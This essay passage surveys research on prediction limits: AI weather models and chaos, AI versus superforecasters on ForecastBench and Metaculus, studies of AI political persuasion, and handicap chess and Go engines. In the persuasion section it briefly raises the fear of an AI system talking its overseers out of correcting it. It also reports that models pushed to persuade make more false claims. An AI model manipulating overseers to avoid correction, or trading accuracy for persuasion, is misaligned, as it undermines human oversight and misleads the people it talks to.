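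### AI models without the butterfly effect

Another objection is that AI models may make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig made tiny changes to Pangu-Weather's starting state and found that the resulting differences lacked the rapid early growth seen in physics-based models. A 2026 follow-up found the same problem in several other AI models. If GraphCast also lacks this growth, the long forecasts may only show that GraphCast, rather than the atmosphere, is predictable for a month.

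Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested four newer models that produce many possible forecasts instead of one. They report that the models struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth of differences between forecasts, but the evidence is limited. They used a single start date, and in three of the models the differences at a scale of about 400 km were already near their maximum at the first step. Only NeuralGCM, which combines physics with machine learning, began with small enough differences to test the growth at that scale, and it failed to reproduce it.

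One explanation, from Hassanzadeh and colleagues, is that the data used to train AI models leave out small, fast processes, so the models learn the average effect of these processes on large weather systems but not how quickly they amplify errors. The researchers tested this on a simple set of equations with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on widely spaced snapshots of the slow variables forecast them about seven times as accurately as one trained on the full data. But errors grew about eight times more slowly in the more accurate network than in the equations themselves.

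Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions that move forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time, showed a similar pattern. As the steps got shorter, rapid error growth appeared and the range of useful forecasts fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. Some of that drop may come from the model's own mistakes building up, since the one-hour version has to run 24 times as often as the 24-hour version. The experiment with the simple equations is stronger evidence, because the researchers knew the true rate of error growth. It shows that a model can forecast well and still be a poor guide to how predictable the system is.

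Vonich and Hakim reply that they compared their forecasts with real weather, not with another run of GraphCast. They think the missing growth of small errors may not be a defect, because such errors may have little effect on large weather systems. Nobody can settle this by observation, since the atmosphere can't be run twice from almost the same state. Physics-based estimates of the limit also depend on models. But the adjusted forecasts relied on hindsight, and physics-based models with different designs mostly agree on a limit of around two to three weeks. That is still the most likely limit for day-to-day weather outside the tropics, though it is less certain than textbooks once implied.

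### Physics, instruments and models

The growth of errors from small features sets a physical limit on forecasting. If the estimates are right, better computers or instruments can't extend detailed forecasts of midlatitude weather much beyond two weeks, and the limit for thunderstorms is even shorter. Averages over longer periods or larger areas can be predictable further ahead.

The accuracy of the starting state depends on instruments and on how well forecasters combine the measurements. Most of the estimated three to five extra days would have to come from improving that accuracy. In *Why AI has trouble predicting the fury of hurricane intensity* (2026), the atmospheric scientist Chanh Kieu explains that direct measurements are sparse over the open ocean, where hurricanes develop, and satellites can't scan a storm's complete structure. Storms can also strengthen quickly, as Hurricane Polo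 did in September 2026 when it grew from a tropical storm to the highest category in 24 hours. Kieu attributes part of AI models' difficulty with intensity to a lack of detail in their training data. That lack of detail may matter less than expected, because Google DeepMind's model predicted storm strength well with a coarse 28 km grid, though the company says that researchers don't yet fully understand why.

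Other errors come from the models and can be fixed without new measurements. ECMWF's AI model underestimated the strength of hurricanes so badly that a simple historical average would have done better. In August 2026 its developers added a small correction, which cut the error to a third of its previous size in tests on the 2025 season (Local 10). *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) found that after about 15 days, some AI models become unstable, drift away from realistic weather or stop following the seasonal cycle. Physics-based models still do better than AI models on record-breaking extremes, according to Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*.

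## Forecasting elections and other world events

Chaos theory gives weather forecasters a rough idea of how far ahead they can predict. There is no comparable theory for elections, wars or company results, and nobody can rerun an election many times to see how often each candidate wins.

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuasion. They think chess is one of relatively few tasks in which human weaknesses let machines far outperform people. In many other tasks, they argue, chance causes a large amount of unavoidable error, and trained people already make few other errors.

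People can be far from the lowest achievable error even when that error is large. Roulette is mostly chance, for example, but a player who makes avoidable mistakes can still improve. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore also depends on the claim that trained forecasters have little left to learn, and their critics mostly dispute that claim.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that expects very fast progress, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group mainly argues that within two to ten years AI will speed up its own development so much that present judgements about what it can't do will stop mattering. It also sees no reason why any limit on how much can be learned from a given amount of experience should fall at the human level, since people differ enormously in how much they learn. It applies the same argument to knowledge of society. Some people learn far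 more than others from history and conversation, and ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day.

This reply shows that Narayanan and Kapoor need evidence for where they put the limit, but it doesn't show that the limit is higher. Many adults play noughts and crosses at the ceiling, which is no coincidence because the ceiling is low. Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, expects events to falsify the predictions about both forecasting and persuasion. The blogger Scott Alexander is more cautious in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026). He generally disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor but admits that he has never found a decisive refutation of their prediction about forecasting. He considers it a good test of whether the human level is special, and expects a decisive answer within two years.

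### The Brier score

Forecasters call the squared error from the earlier rain example the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For a candidate with a 70% chance of winning, as for rain, the best possible forecast has an expected score of 0.21. A forecaster who says 60% can expect 0.22, so being ten percentage points off adds only 0.01. Someone who says 50% about everything always scores 0.25.

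Luck affects the scores on a single question by much more than that 0.01. The perfect forecaster does better than the other by 0.07 if the candidate wins and worse by 0.13 if the candidate loses. After 100 such questions, the forecaster who is always ten points off will have the better score about 12% of the time. The expected gap reaches the usual 95% margin of error after about 320 questions, and a test of that size would detect the gap only half the time. For a forecaster who is five points off, the number rises to about 1,300. Real tests need even more questions because many concern the same war or the same economy and so aren't independent.

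The best possible score depends on what the forecaster can know. In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2024) stress that any statement about irreducible error applies only to a particular set of information. So a forecaster who finds relevant information that isn't in the newspapers can beat a rival who makes perfect use of them.

### Predicting how children's lives turn out

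The best-known evidence that rich data and modern methods may not help much comes from sociology. *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, which used a long-running study of American children born around 2000. The organisers gave 160 teams nearly 13,000 variables on 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grades, the family's material hardship and whether they had been evicted. The teams could train their models on the outcomes for half the families and were tested on others.

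The organisers scored the predictions by how much of the variation between families they explained, where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables chosen by an expert did almost as well. The teams used very different techniques but made large errors on mostly the same families.

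This apparent ceiling may reflect the data, which were the same for every team. In *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks* (2024), Ian Lundberg, Salganik and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the predictions had missed. They distinguish the error that would remain even with the best possible model of the recorded variables from the error that arises because a model hasn't learned the patterns in those variables. Some of the first kind comes from events after the data end, such as a death in the family, and some comes from facts that the survey never asked about or recorded too crudely. The second kind may arise because about 2,000 families are too few for a model to learn the patterns among 13,000 variables.

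Only the later events come close to being a limit that no study could remove. A better questionnaire might have captured some of the missing facts, and the teams might have found more patterns with data on a million families. Lundberg and colleagues still expect many life outcomes to remain unpredictable even with large datasets and complex algorithms. The challenge is therefore good evidence that cleverer methods can gain very little from a fixed dataset. It is weaker evidence about world events, because forecasters can keep looking for more information until the answer is known. The challenge also didn't compare the teams with trained people who knew the families.

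### ForecastBench

Superforecasters are people selected for their record of accuracy. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues identified the first of them in forecasting tournaments that American intelligence agencies funded in the 2010s. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. The ordinary forecasters were clearly far from the ceiling, but it is harder to tell whether the superforecasters were close to it.

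The Forecasting Research Institute compares them with AI systems on ForecastBench, a test that keeps adding questions about the future, so that no system can have seen the answers in training. ForecastBench generates "dataset" questions automatically by applying templates to series such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. "Market" questions come from forecasting websites and prediction markets, where people bet on events, and more often require judgement about one-off events.

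In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and at that rate they would match superforecasters in late 2026. In April 2026, superforecasters still led the closest AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, on a different scale where higher is better (Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026)).

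*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that several systems had roughly caught up with superforecasters by July. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. The institute could not distinguish its accuracy from the superforecasters' (p = 0.41), and on market questions it ranked above their median forecast. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall, although their lower p-values (0.14 to 0.16) make a real human lead more plausible. On a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

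The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024. The newer systems answered different questions, so the institute has to estimate how superforecasters would have done on those questions, and it acknowledges that this estimate gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the comparison measures AI systems against human forecasts from a single point in the past. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

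The market questions have a separate problem, because forecasters receive the current market price along with the question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August with that price. Of those with enough results to judge, 442 did worse than the price, and none did reliably better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. A program that copied the price would have matched or beaten nearly everyone, so parity on these questions may mostly mean that both sides stay close to the price.

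Tests on past questions are even less reliable, because a search engine may return pages that give away the answer. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, discusses a system that scored 0.108 on two past rounds of ForecastBench, against the superforecasters' 0.111. The system's developers found that 1.65% of the search results leaked answers. They also tested it on 64 live markets, but said that was too few to distinguish its accuracy from that of the market consensus.

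### Professionals against bots

The forecasting website Metaculus runs a cleaner comparison, in which people and machines answer the same questions at the same time. A team of ten professional forecasters competes against a team of the ten bots that did best on other questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions on subjects from elections to car deliveries, and the professionals answered 99 of them (Metaculus).

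For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability. If the professionals gave that outcome 70%, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 57%.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
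| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last row comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. The teams' scores would differ by 0.26 if the bots gave 69.8% to something the professionals gave 70%. This gap is far too small to show that the professionals were really better (p = 0.935).

Individual professionals kept a larger lead over the bots. In spring, nine of the ten beat every bot, and in summer four did. Pooling forecasts helped the bots, since the best single bot scored −4.51 in spring, but it helped only when the team was small. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

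The Metaculus Cup is a contest of about fifty questions that anyone can enter. Humans took the first two places in spring 2026. In July, forecasters on the site gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer cup, but one won on 5 September, and other bots came second and fifth. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it (Hindustan Times). The professional tournament is a better test, because winning a contest with hundreds of entrants takes luck as well as skill, and the people who enter the cup are not necessarily the world's best.

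Some bots have also made a lot of money, including one that turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Its developer told Alexander that he couldn't repeat this, because his AI had already taken the easy money. Such profits may come from speed more than accuracy, because a bot can search hundreds of markets a week for mispriced bets, while a person might need hours for each. This fits Noah Smith's expectation that machines would gain more from speed and copying than from better individual judgements. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, whereas the company FutureSearch sells an AI forecast for a few dollars and delivers it in ten minutes.

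### Is the prediction holding?

As of December 2026, no good test shows AI meaningfully outperforming a team of professional forecasters. The spring tournament provides some evidence against a large AI lead at the time. The 95% confidence interval for the bots' lead ran from −4.87 to 2.37, and the upper end is equivalent to the bots giving about 72% to outcomes that the professionals gave 70%.

But the prediction has held for only a year and a half, and AI went from well behind to level in that time. If people are at the ceiling, the bots should now stop improving relative to them; otherwise, the bots should soon pull ahead. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI models would pass its professionals by mid-2027. The change between spring and summer was only about one point, well within the noise (p = 0.784). This might be the start of a plateau, but a similar pause could also occur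 during steady improvement.

In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he wrote that they were close to top human performance and kept improving with more computing power. He now works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company. In July, Alexander guessed that bots were very slightly better in finance and people very slightly better at everything else.

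Even if AI forecasters stopped improving at the human level, that would not prove they had reached the ceiling. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and they use the same news and often the same market prices as human forecasters, so they might stall where human analysis stalls. A clear AI lead would be easier to interpret, although it would matter whether the bots had used information that the professionals lacked. Mantic, a British company, gives its AI specialised datasets from behind paywalls. The comparison may also become harder to run, since human forecasters already use AI for research. Narayanan and Kapoor allowed their human forecasters simple automated tools, but if professionals consult the strongest bot before answering, their scores no longer measure what people can do without it.

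### How much room is left

The width of the confidence interval in the spring results implies that the gap between the teams varied by about 18 points from question to question. For an event with a 70% chance, the gap would vary by roughly that much if one team said 70% and the other said 62%. Two teams with the same information can't both be right when they disagree, so at least one of them was short of the ceiling.

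For small disagreements, a team that plays against a perfect forecaster loses on average half the variance of the gap. Here that is 0.18² / 2, or about 1.6 points a question. The bots lost 1.25. The result is therefore compatible with professionals who were already perfect, given what they knew, and bots that were nearly so. It is equally compatible with two imperfect teams. Any error that both teams share cancels out, just as a mistake that both copies of a Go engine make never affects the result of their game. (The calculation is rough, because some of the questions asked for numbers instead of a yes or no.)

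Daniel Reeves has used a 2010 study he co-wrote to argue that forecasting is close to its ceiling. Prediction markets had errors only 3% smaller than those of a simple statistical model on American football games, and only 6% smaller on film takings. If thousands of people betting money can hardly improve on a simple formula, most of the remaining error may be due to chance.

Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sports leagues try to make games unpredictable by using salary caps and drafts to keep teams equal. Compared with always guessing 50%, the sports markets improved the Brier score by 0.04, while Metaculus professionals improve it by 0.13 on their questions. Reeves and his colleagues had partly anticipated this objection by repeating their test on games between winning and losing teams, where the markets' advantage was still small. But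 these were still football games, and the professionals' larger improvement suggests that world events are more predictable. The professionals still score about 0.12, where 0 is perfect, so no forecaster could improve on them by more than that, and nobody knows how much of the remaining error is chance.

Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will forecast far better than the best people. He uses three analogies to estimate how much better. In one, the best possible forecaster is as far above today's best people as the strongest chess engines are above champions. The analogies imply that, for events that had a market probability of 50% and then happened, the best possible forecaster would have given 54%, 56% or 62% on average.

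Those averages make the improvement look smaller than it is. A well-calibrated forecaster who averages 54% on the events that happen could be giving 64% on half the questions and 36% on the other half. The Brier score would fall from 0.25 to 0.23, a gain as large as the superforecasters' lead over the best model in October 2025. With an average of 62%, the forecasts would be about 74% and 26%, and the score would fall to 0.19. Alexander calls his conversions napkin maths, and nothing connects a chess handicap to the predictability of elections. Still, the figures show that a forecaster could be much better than any person and still be wrong about many events.

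The room for improvement may also depend on how far ahead the forecast is. The Metaculus Cup covers four months, but many governments and companies need forecasts that cover several years. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks human judgement is still better at forecasting that far ahead, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this properly.

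## Political persuasion: larger models and smaller gains

Persuasion, unlike forecasting, depends on another person, who may already have decided, stop reading or return to their old view a week later. The best possible persuader might therefore be only slightly better than a competent writer. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion is specifically about getting people to act against their own interest, and it is much harder to get someone to hand over their savings than to get them to agree with a policy in a survey.

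The opposing worry is superhuman persuasion, AI that changes minds far more effectively than any person can. Elections might then depend on who has the strongest model, and an AI system might talk its human overseers out of correcting it. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, who considered large-scale manipulation of public opinion one of the most plausible and concerning risks of future AI. The paper's experiment tested whether larger models are more persuasive.

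### Single messages

The experiment used 24 language models. The smallest had 70 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and the largest were GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, two of the strongest commercial models of early 2024. Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten American policy issues, such as border restrictions and assisted suicide. A total of 25,982 American adults read an AI message, a human-written message or nothing, and then rated their agreement with the policy from 0 to 100.

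A message from a model of average size raised agreement by 5.8 points. Persuasiveness rose with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so that

gain from making a model k times as large = 1.26 × ln(k) points

Doubling a model's size adds about 0.9 points, and a tenfold increase adds 2.9. Going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters adds as much as going from 100 billion to 1 trillion, although the second step takes a hundred times as many extra parameters. Gaining ten more points would require a model about 2,800 times as large.

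The two commercial models were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters. No model significantly outperformed the human messages, which earlier research had found persuasive.

However, a logarithmic curve never levels off, and more flexible curves didn't fit these data any better, so the evidence for a ceiling comes from a second result. The researchers gave each message one point for being legible, one for staying on topic and one for arguing for the correct side. Once they accounted for this score, a model's size no longer significantly predicted its persuasiveness. Length, readability and emotional or moral language were not reliable predictors either. The commercial models already had full marks, so the researchers expected single messages from larger models to be little more persuasive.

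This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the three-point score is saturated, with dull and brilliant arguments both getting full marks. The result helps explain why tiny models failed to persuade anyone, but it doesn't show that better arguments would have no effect. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that they did not plan this analysis in advance and that some other difference between the models could explain the pattern.

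### What a conversation adds

A model can use more of its abilities in a conversation, where it can answer objections, than in a single message. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. Conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message by 41% for GPT-4o and by 52% for the larger GPT-4.5. Some of the apparent limit on how persuasive single messages can be therefore came from the format.

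The table shows how much different changes added to the shift in opinion.

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in training | 1.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Scoring model picks each reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| Scoring model picks each reply (commercial models) | 0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
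| Information about the user | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size and differed only in post-training, the later stage of training, when developers shape how a model responds. According to the fitted curve, a hundredfold increase in computing would add 3.2 points, less than the difference between these versions. GPT-4.5 probably took more than five times as much computing to train as GPT-4o, but it was less persuasive than the newer version of GPT-4o.

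The scoring model had learned from 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change the user's mind most. It raised the effect of a small open model, which can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Size is therefore a poor measure of how persuasive a model is, and developers can keep finding large gains elsewhere even if returns to size diminish.

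Personalisation helped much less than many people had feared. The researchers gave some models the user's initial opinion and reasons, and sometimes nine further details such as age and party, but no method added more than one point.

The number of factual claims mattered more. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions. Telling the model to use deep canvassing, a technique based on long, sympathetic listening, worked less well than telling it to be as persuasive as possible.

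Telling a model to use facts does not always make it more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave similar instructions to newer models. With these instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the position of 20% of people, up from 17%, while GPT-5 changed the position of 11%, down from 20%.

### More persuasion, less accuracy

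The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims from the conversations, using an AI fact-checker whose ratings closely matched those of professionals, and found that 81% were accurate. For the newer version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when the model was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. This version also made accurate claims less often than the older version of GPT-4o, by 12.5 percentage points.

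The researchers then estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive settings. Opinions would shift by 15.9 points instead of the average 9.4, and the model would make about 22 claims per conversation instead of 5.6. But 30% of the claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. A user would see roughly three times as many true claims as in an average conversation and seven times as many false ones.

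Making false claims doesn't seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one large model to make up information, its accuracy fell but it became no more persuasive. A more likely explanation for the false claims is that a model trying to produce as many supporting facts as possible runs out of good ones.

Users are poor at noticing inaccurate claims. In a later experiment, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and how strongly people felt that the persuader had made things up. A persuader who cares only about changing minds therefore has little reason to be accurate.

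Here, greater persuasive ability makes the output less accurate, but greater general capability doesn't have to. Among models with the same post-training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training on transcripts of successful conversations raised accuracy by almost five percentage points and left persuasion about the same. The trade-off seems to come from what developers and users ask the models to do.

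### Debaters and canvassers against AI

By 2025, AI models had begun to outperform human persuaders. In the first of two experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le, a conversation with an AI model raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. The AI model had an advantage because the video lasted a minute at most and viewers couldn't reply.

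Grok 4 was in both experiments, so it is a rough yardstick for the models released between them. Claude's lead over Grok grew from about 3 percentage points with Sonnet 4 to 7 with Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's model was level with Grok in the first experiment and about 4 points ahead in the second. This suggests that models were still becoming more persuasive in late 2025. But the differences are small enough that chance could explain much of them, and the second experiment had a different mix of participants and arguments.

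Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested AI against stronger human persuaders. In 16,088 text conversations about British policy, participants talked with an AI model or a person without being told which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. The best performers could win £1,000. Some debaters returned after eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

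| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Human skill made some difference, but before coaching, even world-class debaters were less than four points better than ordinary people. None of the 275 people in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

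Most of the AI's advantage came from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). This supports Noah Smith's view about speed, but it doesn't rule out Narayanan and Kapoor's, because the human persuaders worked alone and could not paste in prepared text. A team with a library of good answers might do better.

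Writing more also has a limit. The slowed AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation, while the unrestricted one made about 37 and was about 4 points more persuasive. Across the groups in the study, persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims. If that continued, another 4 points would require tripling the number again, to more than 110 claims. At the unrestricted AI's usual density, these would fill almost 6,000 words and take about 25 minutes to read at 240 words a minute, but the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A model could fit its claims into fewer words, but at some point the reader can't take in any more.

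### From opinions to actions

People can change a survey answer without acting on it, so several of the same researchers also measured behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

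The models and instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, though with so few combinations the true correlation could be as high as about 0.5. But the second experiment also found no clear relationship, and instructions to give facts about the issue, which worked well on opinions, produced the smallest increase in signing (16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of strategies, the largest increase).

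Opinions changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signing increased mostly among people who did. The AI was often persuading people to act on views they already held, which is different from getting them to act against their interests.

The study of expert persuaders came closest to testing this. AI or professional canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by 7. AI had a large lead on a real decision, but the amounts were tiny and many people are happy to give to charity. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about self-interest therefore remains mostly untested. A broader claim that AI can't out-persuade trained people would already be wrong for text conversations with strangers.

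### Decay and attention

Most of the persuasive effect fades. In the 2025 study, people who had talked to GPT-4o kept 36% to 42% of the immediate change after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, leaving the AI ahead by only 1.5 points.

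Repeated conversations might sustain or increase the effect. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of people who discussed one topic with the same model over four weeks, may help researchers test this.

Outside paid studies, starting a conversation is the harder task. A West Virginia congressional campaign sent 23,000 AI-written texts in 2026, and about 400 people, or 1.7%, had a conversation with the chatbot, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Even if each conversation shifted opinion by 13 points, the average shift across all recipients would be about 0.2 points. Making the chatbot 50% more persuasive would raise that average to 0.3. Doubling the number of conversations instead would raise it to 0.4.

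The attention problem is smaller when voters start the conversation themselves. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a man who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. This is still fairly unusual. Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* cites an October 2026 survey in which 8% of American adults had used chatbots for election information. It also describes a Yale study of about 2,500 regular chatbot users, 36% of whom asked for help choosing a Senate candidate. Once users had shared their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%. Nobody had told these chatbots to persuade anyone, but a company that wanted to influence votes would already have people's attention.

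### Where the limit comes from

Much of the limit on persuasion probably comes from the audience. In experiments during three elections, chatbots moved Donald Trump's supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, while similar chatbots shifted opposition voters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points (Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025)). One likely reason is that Americans had already heard a great deal about both candidates. In the study of expert persuaders, the AI's lead was also smaller among people who knew more about the issue.

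There is less evidence that the models themselves have reached a limit. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), most tests ranked more capable models higher, although a high score on one test did not guarantee a high score on another. Moving from single messages to conversations also raised persuasion more than using ten times as much computing would have. Voice, video or a relationship lasting months could raise it further, or could give human persuaders an advantage, since people may be more convincing face to face or when the listener already trusts them.

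## Playing against and alongside people: when perfect play is not the best play

Perfect play means always choosing a move that keeps the best result possible against an opponent who makes no mistakes. This is safe, but it ignores who the opponent is, and other moves may win more often against people.

Suppose a chess player in an equal position is choosing among three moves. The first trades pieces and leaves the opponent an easy draw. The second also leads to a draw with perfect play, but the opponent has to find several difficult replies. The third is a trap that wins if the opponent misses the one good answer and loses otherwise. The table uses invented probabilities that a club player and a stronger player will make a mistake, and assumes that a mistake loses the game.

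| Move | Score against perfect play | Club player errs | Score against club player | Stronger player errs | Score against stronger player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple trade | 0.5 | 2% | 0.51 | 1% | 0.505 |
| Difficult position | 0.5 | 30% | 0.65 | 15% | 0.575 |
| Trap | 0 | 75% | 0.75 | 37.5% | 0.375 |

A perfect player has no reason to prefer the second move to the first and would never set the trap. The trap is the best of the three moves against the club player but the worst against the stronger player.

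The choice matters even more in a lost position. In a 2024 forum thread, *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, Kaufman discusses a position where Black could give up a rook or allow a brilliant checkmate. He recommends allowing the checkmate, because even a grandmaster might miss it, while giving up the rook amounts to resigning.

### Go engines that give handicaps

A player who gives a handicap starts in a lost position. After winning his two-stone match against KataGo, Shin Jin-seo said AI's weakness seemed to be that it was "too perfect" and took no desperate risks when behind (The Korea Times). In the last game, his estimated chance of winning never fell below 95%.

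KataGo gets some practice at making things difficult for a weaker player. In some of its training games, one side searches up to eight times as many positions per move as the other, and both sides are given this difference as an input. The side with more search learns to aim for positions where its opponent is likely to make mistakes, while the side with less search learns to keep things simple. Both sides use the same neural network, so if a particular trick works too well, the weaker side learns to avoid it. The stronger side therefore learns mostly general strategies, such as keeping the position complicated.

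KataGo's developer, David Wu, considers this a minor part of its training. KataGo learns from it where a copy of itself given less time would go wrong. Those positions are often difficult for people too, but KataGo learns nothing from it about mistakes that only people make. Wu has no hard data, but he is fairly confident that at handicaps of more than six stones, professionals and top amateurs do better against much weaker players than KataGo would. To build an engine for such games, he would start by modelling human play. Shin's result therefore doesn't show how many stones an engine built for handicap games could give him.

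### Chess without a knight, rook or queen

Volunteers have built such engines for chess. They started with Leela Chess Zero and used a setting called contempt, which makes the engine treat its opponent as weaker than itself. They then trained special networks, as Kaufman and other contributors explain in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. In the training games, Leela starts a piece down against a network that imitates human players. The two never swap colours, so the new network learns how to play a piece down with one colour and how people reply with the other. Training each network took roughly 100,000 to 500,000 games.

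More search did not always help these engines. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) measured how often Leela, starting without its queen, beat a fixed opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

As an ordinary search continues, it concentrates on the opponent's best replies. It eventually finds the answer to every trick, so Leela stops trying tricks that would work on a weaker opponent. Joshi's method stops updating the opponent's replies after a small number of visits. If the search has by then visited one reply six times and another four times, it keeps choosing them 60% and 40% of the time, even if it later finds that the second wins for the opponent. Leela can then search its own moves more deeply while still allowing for the opponent's mistakes.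 The change added about 150 Elo points against people online.

The table shows how Leela has done against strong players.

| Leela starts without | Opponent | Time for each player | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 minutes + 10 seconds a move | 15–3 |
| A knight | Grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura | A few minutes | 14–2 |
| A rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 9.5–4.5 |
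| A rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 44.5–14.5 |
| A rook | 17 players rated from 1,900 to 2,463 | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 22–9 |
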